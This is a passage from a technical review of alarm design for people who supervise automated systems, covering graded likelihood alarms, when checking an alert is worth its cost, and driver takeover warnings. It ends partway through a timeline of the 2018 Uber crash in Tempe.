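Equal penalties for misses and needless repairs also favored the conservative alarm. Suppose again that a miss is 13 times as bad as a needless repair, so that even a yellow warning is worth answering. At the experiment's base rate, following every conservative alarm gives a total harm of 102, as before. A person using the four-stage alarm who answers every red and amber signal and half of the yellow ones would have 4 misses and 25 needless repairs, for a total of 77. Users of the conservative alarm can't reach that total, because it shows the yellow cases as green. But a person who responds as the four-stage students did in the earlier experiment would have a total of about 136. The graded system does better here only if people know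 how harmful a miss is and take that into account when they respond to warnings.

The participants were also students who worked for about two hours, knew their system's exact track record and had no experience with the process. A professional might recognize which yellow warnings deserve attention, but someone who has ignored yellow warnings for a year may no longer notice them.

### A null result with pilots

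Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no general benefit from a third alert level. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a display of nearby traffic. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half would come too close, with the limit set at three miles. The binary system gave a red border or the spoken words "conflict conflict". The graded system added an amber border or "traffic traffic" for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away.

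The type of alert had no overall effect on how fast or accurately the pilots detected conflicts. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with graded alerts, mostly because of the visual ones. Graded alerts also sped up responses when tracking was easy but slowed them when it was hard. In the second experiment, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with graded alerts when tracking was hard. The extra level hurt the pilots when they were busiest, which is the opposite of what Sorkin and colleagues had found.

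The pilots probably gained so little because the top-level alerts were barely more reliable than the binary ones. In the second experiment, 30 of the 42 top-level alerts were true, a PPV of 0.71, while the binary system's PPV was about 0.7. The pilots therefore had no reason to take a top-level alert more seriously than a binary one, and they also had to interpret a middle level that was right half the time. In the first experiment, the top level had a PPV of 0.81, against 0.78 for the binary alarm. In the chemical plant, by contrast, grading raised the PPV of the red signal from 0.43 to 0.88.

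The middle level also depended on predicted distance, so it identified close cases rather than giving an estimated probability of conflict. The pilots could look at the traffic for themselves, so any information in the alert was less valuable to them than to the students in the chemical plant. These experiments therefore show that an extra level can have drawbacks, but they are a weak test of grading by likelihood.

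### Graded alarms in a nuclear control simulator

Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) got a much more favorable result in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*. Sixty students regulated a simulated water system on one screen and handled alarms on another for two faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured tube in a steam generator. Students could ignore an alarm or open the fault's indicators and make a diagnosis. When the steam line had broken, the indicators for the ruptured tube could be misleading.

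Half of the two-state alarms were true. The three-state system divided the signals into "Alarm", true 90% of the time, and "Warning", true 10% of the time. "OK" was always correct in both systems. Ragsdale and colleagues measured sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which steam-line alarms to answer | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Diagnosing the steam-line fault | 0.92 | 0.97 |
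| Diagnosing the tube fault | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The design made the large improvement in the first row almost inevitable, because all the two-state alarms looked the same and students could do no better than chance at picking the true ones, while the three-state labels were right nine times out of ten. The gains in diagnosis are smaller but more informative. Three-state alarms helped most with the tube fault when its indicators could mislead, because the label then gave students a second piece of evidence.

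Grading also had an unwanted effect. When the steam-line fault had three-state alarms and the tube fault had two-state ones, students tended not to open the steam-line indicators. They therefore did not know whether that fault had occurred, so they could not tell whether to believe the tube indicators. Designers who give people a good reason to skip low-likelihood alerts should find out what other information people got from checking them.

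Ragsdale and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator was simple and that the students were not plant operators. The detector also sorted its own alerts far better than many real detectors do. Because no group saw only the 90% alarms, the experiment can't show whether the warnings added anything.

### Showing confidence continuously

A designer could also display the machine's confidence continuously instead of in stages. McGuirl and Sarter tried this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, with a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also had a trend display showing its current confidence and how that had changed.

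The pilots with the trend display had fewer stalls caused by icing, were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. These results are more persuasive than points lost over containers because they come from trained pilots on a task with real consequences for the simulated flight.

However, the other pilots had no case-by-case information. The experiment shows that up-to-date confidence can help, but an aid that announced "low", "medium" or "high" confidence might have helped just as much.

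Other tests of confidence information have been less encouraging. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed the format of an automated aid's cues in a signal-detection task, hoping to help people combine the cues with their own judgment. This did not change how much people depended on the aid. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had people manage uninhabited vehicles with automated advice. Making the automation more transparent helped people use the advice more accurately, but showing them its confidence level did not.

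People in these two tasks could judge the case for themselves, whereas the students in the chemical plant had only the signal. How useful a confidence figure is probably depends on how much it adds to what the person can already see. It also depends on how well low confidence identifies wrong advice, and many machines' scores do this poorly.

A trend display can show that confidence has been falling for five minutes, and it has no threshold at which a small change in the score turns a green light yellow. But the supervisor has to look at it and decide what figure is low enough to act on. A graded alert attracts the supervisor's attention, and its thresholds for action are set in advance. For a process that changes gradually, it makes sense to use a graded alert to call the supervisor and a trend display to show how the problem developed. Separate outputs, such as answers or documents, have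 no trend to show, so the confidence figure can appear with the alert.

### Choosing the number of stages

The number of useful stages depends on how many different things the supervisor can do. Take the delivery robot from the earlier example, and suppose that a collision would be as bad as 100 minutes of delay. Slowing the robot costs 1 minute and prevents 60% of the expected harm. Stopping it costs 10 minutes and prevents all of it. If p is the chance that the robot is lost and will collide, the expected costs are:

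- carry on: 100p
- slow down: 1 + 40p
- stop: 10

Slowing down is better than carrying on when p is above 1/60, or about 1.7%, and stopping is better than slowing down when p is above 22.5%. If the score is calibrated, the robot should therefore give no alert below 1.7%, a warning between the two thresholds, and an alarm above 22.5%. A fourth stage would need a fourth response. If slowing down added 6 minutes, both thresholds would be at 10%, and the warning stage would have no purpose.

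The experiments give only loose support for a particular number of stages, though more than four seem to add little benefit. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) compared three, four and five stages with 48 people. Four and five stages led to more correct decisions than three, but five were no better than four, so the paper recommends four. In an older experiment by Shurtleff (1991), described by Zirk and colleagues, four-stage and eight-stage aids both outperformed a binary one, but the graded aids did not differ from one another.

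Four stages may have worked better than three because of where the thresholds were set. In the chemical plant, the three-stage system's second threshold was so high that the warnings mixed amber cases with yellow ones. Neither Wiczorek and colleagues nor Zirk and colleagues tested three stages with the second threshold between yellow and amber. That system would give 34 alarms with a PPV of 0.68 and 34 warnings with a PPV of 0.18. If people followed its alarms as faithfully as they followed the conservative binary alarm, they would do as well as they did with the binary alarm, and they could still use the warnings when a miss would be especially serious. A designer should try this system before adding a fourth stage.

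### Placing the thresholds

The thresholds from the cost calculation are a starting point, because people may not respond as the calculation assumes. The designer can run stored cases through the proposed thresholds and work out each stage's PPV, its number of alerts per hour and its share of the critical events.

A top stage needs a PPV high enough that people will respond to nearly all of its alerts. In the chemical plant, people did so when the PPV was around 0.7 or higher, though supervisors who fear a miss may accept a lower one. The stage must also contain enough events to be useful. At a base rate of 30 in 1,000, raising the top threshold until the PPV was 0.88 again would leave less than one of the 30 events in the top stage, and nearly all the others would be among the warnings.

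If the warning stage has a PPV of only a few percent, people will probably ignore its warnings, so the designer should not count the events in it as caught. These cases may belong on a status display or in the log, like other information that needs no action.

Each extra threshold needs its own deadband, because a score can flicker back and forth across it. A problem that rises from yellow to red should appear as one entry that changes color. An announcement is useful when the problem moves to a more serious stage, but usually not when it moves back down.

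The final comparison should include a conservative binary alarm that uses the same detector, because most studies of graded alarms have left it out. Supervisors in the trial need to face realistic consequences for both kinds of mistake and work through periods of heavy and light workload. If they respond to every stage above a certain level and ignore everything below it, regardless of circumstances, a single threshold at that level is enough.

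### Wording and color

The four-stage system in the chemical plant described the molecular weight as "ok", "potentially too high", "probably too high" or "too high". The labels were clearly ordered, but "probably too high" had a PPV of 0.50, and one in eight "too high" alarms was false. At a base rate of 30 in 1,000, the "probably too high" stage would be right 7% of the time. The meaning of such words depends on the base rate, so a designer may have to change a system's messages when moving it to a new site, even if the thresholds stay the same.

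A figure from recent records is harder to misunderstand. A supervisor who reads "About 1 in 5 of these warnings is correct" knows what to expect, so a false warning looks like a normal event instead of a malfunction. The students in the chemical plant had seen the true counts for every stage before the main block began, so their sensible use of the stages does not show that people can learn the differences from words and colors alone.

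The labels should also keep likelihood apart from urgency. Sorkin and colleagues called their top state "urgent signal", although it meant that a signal was very likely to be present. A possible brake failure can be urgent even when it is unlikely, and a misspelled name can wait until tomorrow even when the error is certain. If both matter, the message can give them separately, as in "Position uncertain, 1 in 5 chance of error, 20 seconds to junction". Using green for "possible signal", as Sorkin and colleagues did, is also risky today because people expect green to mean that nothing is wrong. Some supervisors can't distinguish red from green or amber, so the wording or screen position has to identify the stage as well.

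Each message should include the response that justified giving the stage its own threshold. For the delivery robot, "Slow down" and "Stop" are more useful than "Warning" and "Alarm". If the designer can't write different instructions for two stages, the designer should probably merge them.

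## Letting supervisors check an alert before acting

A supervisor who can look at other evidence can act on an alert, ignore it, or check it before deciding. In laboratory experiments, the option to check nearly eliminates the cry-wolf effect as long as people have time to use it. But checking takes time from other work, and people often check when they would do better not to.

### When a check is worth its time

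Let C be the cost of a check, including the other work it displaces and any harm from the delay. As before, p is the PPV, F the cost of a needless response and M the cost of a miss. If the check always reveals the truth, a supervisor who checks pays C and then makes the right decision. Acting without a check costs (1 − p)F on average, and ignoring the alert costs pM. Checking is therefore the cheapest option when

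C / M < p < 1 − C / F

Supervisors do better to ignore an alert if its chance of being true is below the lower limit, and to act at once if that chance is above the upper limit. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gives an equivalent rule and credits it to Jessie Yang.

If a miss (M) and a needless response (F) are equally bad and a check (C) is a quarter as bad as either, checking is worthwhile at PPVs between 0.25 and 0.75. If a miss is 13 times as bad as a needless response, and a check is still a quarter as bad as a needless response, the upper limit stays at 0.75 but the lower one drops to about 0.02, so checking is worthwhile even for alerts that are nearly always false. If C is greater than FM / (F + M), the lower limit is above the upper one, and checking isn't worthwhile at any PPV.

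Real checks can be wrong. Suppose that 30% of alerts are true (a PPV of 0.3), a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless response, and a check is a quarter as bad as a needless response. If a needless response counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per alert is 0.25 with a perfect check, 0.7 if the supervisor acts without checking, and 3 if the supervisor ignores the alert. If the check overlooks 10% of true alerts and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones, the average loss is 0.62. If it overlooks 20% of true alerts and still confirms 10% of false ones, the average loss is 0.92, and the supervisor would do better to act on every alert without checking.

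A supervisor who checks every alert correctly and acts only on the true ones will respond to a share of alerts equal to the positive predictive value (PPV). In a log that records only final responses, this looks like probability matching. The designer can distinguish checking from probability matching by logging the checks or by comparing response rates for true and false alerts.

### Checks of 8 and 14 seconds

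In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues added a check to the simulated chemical plant and tested 80 students at the same five PPVs. To check a container, a student selected it from a menu and, after two seconds, saw a heat image that always showed whether the product was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds in total, during which the student could not order chemicals.

When students could not check alarms, more than half of those with a PPV of 0.1 ignored nearly all of them. When students could check, none of the 32 with a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored nearly all alarms, and only two ignored more than half. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7. At 0.9, students acted without checking more often than they checked, though only four or five of the 16 did so for nearly all alarms.

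Students made the best decisions when alarms were least reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are true) of 0.1 and to 95% at 0.3. At PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, they accepted many alarms without checking and responded correctly to only 82% and 87%. Answering every alarm at a PPV of 0.9 would have been right about 90% of the time, so checking brought that group no overall gain.

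Treating every alarm as false at a PPV of 0.1 is right nine times out of ten, and so is treating every alarm as true at a PPV of 0.9. Students accepted a 10% risk of a needless repair but not of a missed fault, even though both mistakes lost them the same number of points. The chemical-plant story may partly explain this, and Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to accept a mistake made by following an aid than one made by ignoring it.

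In the third experiment, 60 students had to check pressure as well as temperature, which took about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat fewer alarms than the students in the second experiment, but their checking varied with PPV in much the same way. Only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Students also used the check when there was no alarm. In the second experiment, they checked almost no green lights when the NPV was 0.98, but about 40% when it was 0.93. A designer who estimates workload only from the number of alerts may therefore overlook many checks.

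### The price of checking everything

The students in the second experiment, who could check alarms, completed fewer chemical orders than those in the first, who could not. At PPVs of 0.5 or below, they averaged 60.5 orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call checking alarms with very low PPVs "over-checking".

The points system allows a rough estimate of whether the checking was excessive. The 14 lost orders were worth about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1, there were about 42 alarms per block, and ignoring them all would have been right 90% of the time. Checking raised this to 98%, or three or four more correct decisions, worth about 13 points, so it lost about 8 points overall. At a PPV of 0.3, the same calculation gives a gain of about 47 points against the 21-point loss.

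The result at 0.1 should be treated as close because the order figures are averages across three groups and come from different students in each experiment. If catching a fault had been worth twice as much, checking would have been worthwhile at 0.1 too. The students' caution would therefore be sensible in many safety-related jobs.

Designers can calculate how long supervisors will spend checking per true alert by dividing the time per check by the PPV. With eight-second checks and a PPV of 0.1, supervisors spend 80 seconds per true alert. With three-minute checks and a PPV of 0.09, they spend about 33 minutes.

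### What happens when people are busier

In the fourth experiment, 60 students also had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order. This third task led students to ignore more alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and accept more without checking at 0.7. Three of the 12 students with a PPV of 0.1 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Checking was still the most common response at 0.3 and 0.5. With the third task, students also checked fewer green lights, about 9% instead of 40% at an NPV of 0.93.

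The cost rule predicts a change in this direction. With a third task, each check takes more away from other work, which raises the lower limit and reduces the upper one. But the students still checked more alarms at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, although a guess was equally likely to be right at both. They were less reluctant to risk a miss, but still somewhat reluctant.

A check option can therefore fail when the supervisor is busiest, so it is no substitute for removing needless alerts.

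### Actual and optimal checking

Schuler tested 125 students in a simulation where checking was much more disruptive. In each of 100 ten-second trials, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated aid announced whether a set of images contained a threat. The student could switch to the images, which always showed whether there was a threat, but could not see the tracking task while viewing them.

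Students scored about 4 fewer tracking points in trials with a check, and a correct decision about a threat earned at most 5 points. With these figures, checking would help only if the PPV were both above 0.79 and below 0.21, which is impossible, so it was never worthwhile. The best strategy was to ignore every alarm when the PPV was below 0.5 and answer every alarm when it was above 0.5.

| PPV | Alarms checked, first quarter | Alarms checked, last quarter | Best strategy | Alarms treated that way, last quarter |
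|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 66% | 59% | Ignore | 36% |
| 0.33 | 63% | 54% | Ignore | 28% |
| 0.46 | 85% | 65% | Ignore | 5% |
| 0.57 | 65% | 40% | Answer | 53% |
| 0.67 | 65% | 44% | Answer | 54% |

Students checked less as they gained experience, but they were still checking 40% to 65% of alarms at the end. In the group with a PPV of 0.18, each check lost about 3 points compared with ignoring the alarm. The cry-wolf effect also returned there, and the share of alarms that students ignored without checking rose from 8% to 36%.

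The estimate of how much a check hurt tracking is uncertain because it comes from comparing trials with and without checks. It may partly reflect differences in tracking skill between students who checked often and those who did not. Schuler acknowledges that checking hurt tracking more than intended. The students were not told the aid's accuracy in advance and had to learn it from feedback after each trial. In later work for the same dissertation, people who had this information in advance adjusted slightly faster.

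Schuler also pooled results from 22 studies of people doing two or more tasks with an imperfect aid. As the PPV rose, people acted on more alarms without checking and checked fewer of them. The two trend lines cross at a PPV of about 0.7, which is a useful first guess for where people will stop checking most alarms. However, only three of the studies reported how often people checked alarms, and the crossing point probably depends on how much time and effort a check takes.

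### Combining graded alarms with a check

Grading alerts could reduce unnecessary checks by showing people which ones they can accept at once. When students in the chemical plant could check alerts, those with a binary system checked 92% of its alarms. Those with a three-stage system checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the more reliable alarms. The three-stage group made about as few mistakes as the binary group and completed more orders.

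The three-stage alarm did not reduce checks by much, because 52 of the 68 alerts were warnings. The percentages imply about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with 63 for the binary alarm. Grading alerts would save a smaller share of checks when failures are rare. With the same detector and 30 critical cases in 1,000, only 42 of about 570 alerts would be red.

Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey ran two more studies of this combination in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. Changing the proportions of the different alert types did not affect performance. When the researchers made checks more demanding, graded alarms had no advantage over binary ones. This is surprising, because avoiding a check saves more when checks are demanding. One possible explanation is that people with a binary alarm also check less when checks are demanding,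 which would remove much of the difference between the groups. A designer should test graded alerts with a check that takes as long as the real one, since an advantage found with a quick check may disappear.

### What evidence to show with a low-confidence alert

The heat image in the chemical plant was separate from the alarm system and always right. Evidence about a machine's own doubtful output is harder to find. The machine's explanation of its answer may repeat the misreading that caused the error, and showing the confidence score again adds nothing. It is better to show what the machine was working from:

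| Doubtful output | Evidence to show | Error that the evidence may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Amount read from an invoice | The scanned invoice beside the amount | The supplier charged the wrong amount |
| Word in a transcript | A few seconds of the recording | The word is a name the supervisor doesn't know |
| Claim in a summary | The passage it came from | Another passage contradicts it |
| Robot's estimated position | Live video beside the map | Two streets look alike |

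Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested whether people would give up points for a second look at a raw image. Their 72 students saw a blurred picture for one second, with a cue about whether it contained a certain digit. They could give up 2 points to see the picture for another three seconds. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost 10 for a wrong one, so a second look was worth taking if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

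Half of the conditions presented the task as cancer screening and the others as sorting two types of tissue. Students looked again more often in the cancer version, although the points were the same. The difference appeared mainly with a system prone to false alarms. Telling supervisors what a miss would lead to may therefore encourage them to check alerts that are often false. As in the chemical plant, the students also wanted to check when the system reported no problem, and they did so more often than after "target" cues.

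A second automated system can do some of the checking, like the second cargo screener in the example from Cazares. For a doubtful invoice, a different text reader could process the same scan, if it tends to make different mistakes. A fresh copy of the same model is a poor choice, because the copies that Kaddour and colleagues tested as reviewers greatly overestimated how often the original's solutions worked.

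Checking an alert takes less time when the evidence appears with it. In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity*, 100 students responded to alarms while doing a tracking task. Those who got information about each alarm's validity as it sounded responded less often but more appropriately. Highlighting the doubtful part of an image or document can save more time, but supervisors also need to see the rest. The airport screeners described earlier missed more knives when the system drew its frame in the wrong place.

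Before relying on a check, the designer should test it by giving supervisors a mix of right and wrong outputs whose correctness is already known. The test should measure how long each check takes, how many wrong outputs people catch and how many right ones they reject. The designer can use these figures to judge whether checking an alert is better than acting on it or ignoring it without a check. This testing matters because, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, the check in their study removed all doubt, and nobody knows how people would respond to one that removed only some of it.

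### When there is no evidence or no time

If the supervisor has nothing to check an alert against, asking for confirmation causes delay without adding information. The designer can try to provide independent evidence, for example by fitting a second sensor or letting the supervisor phone the customer. Otherwise, the supervisor needs a fixed rule, like the one pilots follow for collision-avoidance warnings.

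If there is evidence to check but too little time to check it, the machine may be able to give the supervisor more time. Suppose the delivery robot gives its alert 10 seconds before it will roll into the road. The supervisor needs nine seconds to look at the video and stop the robot. Comparing the video with a map takes another five, which is too long. If the robot halves its speed when the alert starts, the supervisor has 20 seconds for a task that takes 14.

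When slowing down does not give enough time, the machine can take the safer action first and let the supervisor check afterwards. This suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as stopping a robot on an empty pavement or holding a payment for an hour, but not shutting down a plant that takes a day to restart. If the machine has no safe action, the supervisor has to act on the alert without checking it, and the designer should expect response rates like those of people who cannot check alerts.

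## Applying the methods to driver assistance

A driver usually has only seconds to respond to an alert, which is too little time to check it the way someone would check an invoice or a transcript. But a glance at the road often shows whether the alert is true, so false alerts affect drivers differently from people who have only the alert to go on.

### What each signal asks of the driver

A collision warning prompts someone who is already driving to brake or steer. It signals a danger on the road, not uncertainty about the automation, but most of the evidence on false alerts in cars comes from these warnings. A takeover request alerts the driver that the car is about to stop driving itself. An uncertainty display shows how well the automation is working and prompts the driver to watch more closely or prepare to take over.

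The demand also depends on the level of automation, which the engineering society SAE grades from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may read or write emails until the car signals them to take over.

| Signal | What the driver has to do | Time available in typical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Brake or steer | About 2 seconds |
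| Takeover request | Look up, understand the traffic, resume driving | 3 to 30 seconds |
| Uncertainty display | Watch more closely, prepare to take over | No fixed limit |

Researchers disagree about how much notice a takeover request should give. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), the request came 7 seconds before the system's limit, and the automation kept driving until the driver pressed a button or the car reached the limit. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a voice gave people who might have been asleep 30 seconds to take over, a tone sounded every five seconds, and the car stopped itself when the time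 ran out.

Drivers can often tell whether a collision warning was false, because they can see whether there was a hazard, but they can seldom tell whether a takeover request was false.

### False alarms and alarms that drivers understand

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether it matters why an alarm is needless. They call an alarm false if the driver can see no reason for it, and unnecessary if the driver can see what set it off but does not need the help. An unnecessary alarm is therefore a kind of nuisance alert.

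Sixty-four participants drove through a simulated town for about 27 minutes at 35 mph and encountered the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a large vehicle that drifted into the driver's lane and moved back. The other five required the driver to brake or steer. One group of 16 drivers had no warning system, and a second got alarms only for the five real dangers. A third group also got alarms for the 12 harmless events. The fourth got alarms for the real dangers and 12 extra alarms 100 meters before or after the harmless events, so the alarms seemed random. In both the third and fourth groups, 5 of the 17 alarms signaled real dangers, a PPV of 0.29. Half of the drivers in each group also had to search through lists on a touchscreen.

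| | Accurate alarms | Unnecessary alarms added | False alarms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Drivers braked at the extra alarms | no extra alarms | 82% of the time | 35% of the time |
| Average drop in speed at the extra alarms | no extra alarms | 7.5 mph | 0.5 mph |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The braking figures partly reflect the events themselves, because drivers often slow down for a vehicle in their lane without any alarm. Responses to the real dangers are a fairer test, since all three groups with a system got the same alarms for them. In four of the five dangers, the drivers with unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including the one with the accurate system. The drivers with false alarms slowed down about as little as those with no system, and they swerved more than the other two groups with alarms.

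Two systems with the same PPV thus had opposite effects on how people responded to true alarms. A driver who can see the cause of an alarm has already checked it with almost no effort, and also learns what sets the system off, so the next alarm with a visible cause is easier to believe. When an alarm is random, the driver learns only that the system makes mistakes. Lees and Lee recommend that designers put more effort into eliminating false alarms than unnecessary ones.

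The result may not extend to every kind of danger. Lees and Lee modeled the four dangers on the four types of harmless event, so the unnecessary alarms gave drivers practice with situations that later turned serious. The fifth danger was a parked car that suddenly pulled out. The groups did not differ reliably in that case, although one event per driver is a weak test. The drivers also got an alarm about every minute and a half, whereas drivers in a field test that Lees and Lee cite got about one warning per 100 miles. Unnecessary alarms might also become annoying over months of driving.

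Among the drivers who were busy with the touchscreen, even those whose system gave false alarms lifted off the accelerator sooner than those with no system.

A low-confidence alert is harder for a driver to understand because its cause is often inside the machine. A driver can see worn lane markings but not a misaligned camera. Stating the cause, as in "Lane markings unclear", gives the driver something to look for and might make an alert that required no action seem unnecessary rather than false.

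### Two driving studies from 2026

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people short clips of real dashcam footage and asked them to spot hazards as fast as they could. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and three beeps warned of most of the hazards. The 46 participants responded faster with the beeps than without, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. Beeps half a second before the hazard helped most, though people then got the hazard's side of the road wrong slightly more often.

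The second experiment added false alarms. Half of the clips contained no hazard, and 48 new participants heard beeps in 100 of 200 clips. For one group, 80 of the 100 beeps were true warnings (a PPV of 0.8), and for the other, 50 were (a PPV of 0.5). When there was a hazard, the beeps made neither group faster or more accurate.

At a PPV of 0.5, ignoring the beeps was the right decision. Half of all the clips contained a hazard, so a beep carried no information. At 0.8 the beeps were informative, and students in the chemical plant followed nearly all alarms that were about as reliable. But those students had nothing else to go on, whereas these drivers found more than 90% of the hazards by looking. A beep that does not show where the danger is adds little for someone already watching closely.

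Song and Wolfe suggest that people tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session, and that 20 was too many. That is possible, but the second experiment also introduced clips without hazards and changed the task, so the false alarms may not be the only reason the benefit disappeared. The participants also did not ignore the beeps entirely. In clips without a hazard, they answered sooner if they had heard a false alarm.

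Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, used far fewer alerts. Each of their 80 participants drove on a simulated highway for 28 minutes and got three alerts to make way for an emergency vehicle. Each alert began about 18 seconds before the vehicle would pass. One of the three was false, and no vehicle came. Half of the drivers got it first, and the others got it second. The researchers measured how long each driver delayed the emergency vehicle by staying in its way.

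| Order of alerts | Delay at the first true alert | Delay at the second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |
| False, true, true | 8.5 s | 4.0 s |

After a single false alert at the start, the average delay was more than 8 seconds when an emergency vehicle did come. By the third alert, both groups had experienced one true and one false alert, and the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance. Weibull and colleagues conclude that the share of false alerts probably matters more than their order. Still, designers have good reason to avoid false alerts in a driver's first days with a system, when the driver has had no true alerts to offset them.

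Spoken alerts led to shorter delays than written dashboard alerts (3.4 seconds versus 5.4). An alert's form can therefore matter as well as its reliability, particularly for someone who is already looking at something else.

### Why the simulator evidence conflicts

The wider research on collision warnings has mixed results. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, and one in which false alarms may have slowed responses to real dangers. They also cite studies in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates, and others in which warnings with more than 20% false alarms still made drivers brake sooner than no warnings. In one experiment, drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system were less affected when it missed a critical event.

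The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. An unreliable warning can be worse than a reliable one and still be better than none, as it was for the distracted drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment. The number of false alarms also varied. Song and Wolfe point out that the studies with little or no harm from false alarms had eight or fewer in a session, while their own participants heard at least 20. In a continuous simulated drive, people can often find a plausible reason for an alarm, so some alarms that researchers counted as false may have seemed merely unnecessary to the drivers.

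Measured compliance also depends on which reactions the researchers count. In *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two thirds of drivers lifted off the accelerator after a false warning, but only about 6% braked. Compliance would therefore be high if any reaction counted, but very low if only braking did.

Evidence from real roads is more favorable to the warnings. Song and Wolfe cite analyses of police-reported crashes in which forward collision warnings reduced crash rates, even though only a small share of them come before a near-collision. These warnings are fairly rare, and drivers can usually see what caused them. Drivers may be less tolerant of a low-confidence alert that comes often and for no visible reason.

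### When the automation signals its own uncertainty

Two experiments from 2013 started much of the work on uncertainty displays. In one, *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues had people do other tasks while a simulated car drove itself. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen an uncertainty symbol kept a longer time to collision than those who had not. They also better understood that the system could fail, and trusted it more.

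Helldin and colleagues showed drivers the automation's uncertainty as a set of abstract bars. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), these drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less. The two results conflict on trust but not on safety, since drivers responded better in both. Lower trust may be good if drivers trusted the car too much to begin with. A later simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, found that a display with several levels of uncertainty helped drivers match their trust to the system's condition, and that drivers adjusted their behavior to the level shown.

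A signal of doubt can also prepare the driver for a takeover request. In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had the car ask the driver to watch the road 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing. Seven seconds later, it asked the driver to take over if it had detected pedestrians. In the comparison condition, drivers got only the takeover request, 5 seconds before a collision. Drivers in both conditions therefore had about 5 seconds to act after the takeover request, but those who had already been watching the road responded faster and kept a longer time to collision. They also reported a lower workload and more trust.

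Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested a similar preparatory alert online with 60 people. With the alert, participants felt better prepared and better understood the reason for the takeover request, but switching tasks became only modestly easier. These results are mainly ratings, which are weaker evidence than response times in a simulator.

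An uncertainty signal doesn't help when the automation is confident and wrong. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied these silent failures with 48 drivers in a simulator. Some drivers saw colored boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. During a failure, the box around a pedestrian might be missing, or the path might run through a hazard, but no alert sounded. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. Drivers can compare the displays with the road itself, so they can notice errors that the car's confidence score doesn't reveal.

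Few experiments have varied how often the signal proves unnecessary. Beller and colleagues compared high and low reliability of the automation, not different shares of unnecessary uncertainty signals. Lu and colleagues compared drivers' responses with and without the earlier request. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) reports the closest test, in which one group got eight true takeover requests and another got four true and four false ones. The researchers used the false requests to produce different levels of trust, which they then tried to predict from bodily signals. Because the experiment included only PPVs of 1 and 0.5, it cannot show at what share of needless requests drivers stop responding. Designers of uncertainty signals have to rely on the findings from collision warnings and the chemical plant, or test this themselves.

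### How Uber handled false alarms before the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an operator supervised from behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

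Uber's engineers were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it held back any braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took control. The company called this delay "action suppression". The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
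| 5.6 s | The car first detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Her classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 s | The software detects an emergency, and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 s | The operator looks back at the road |
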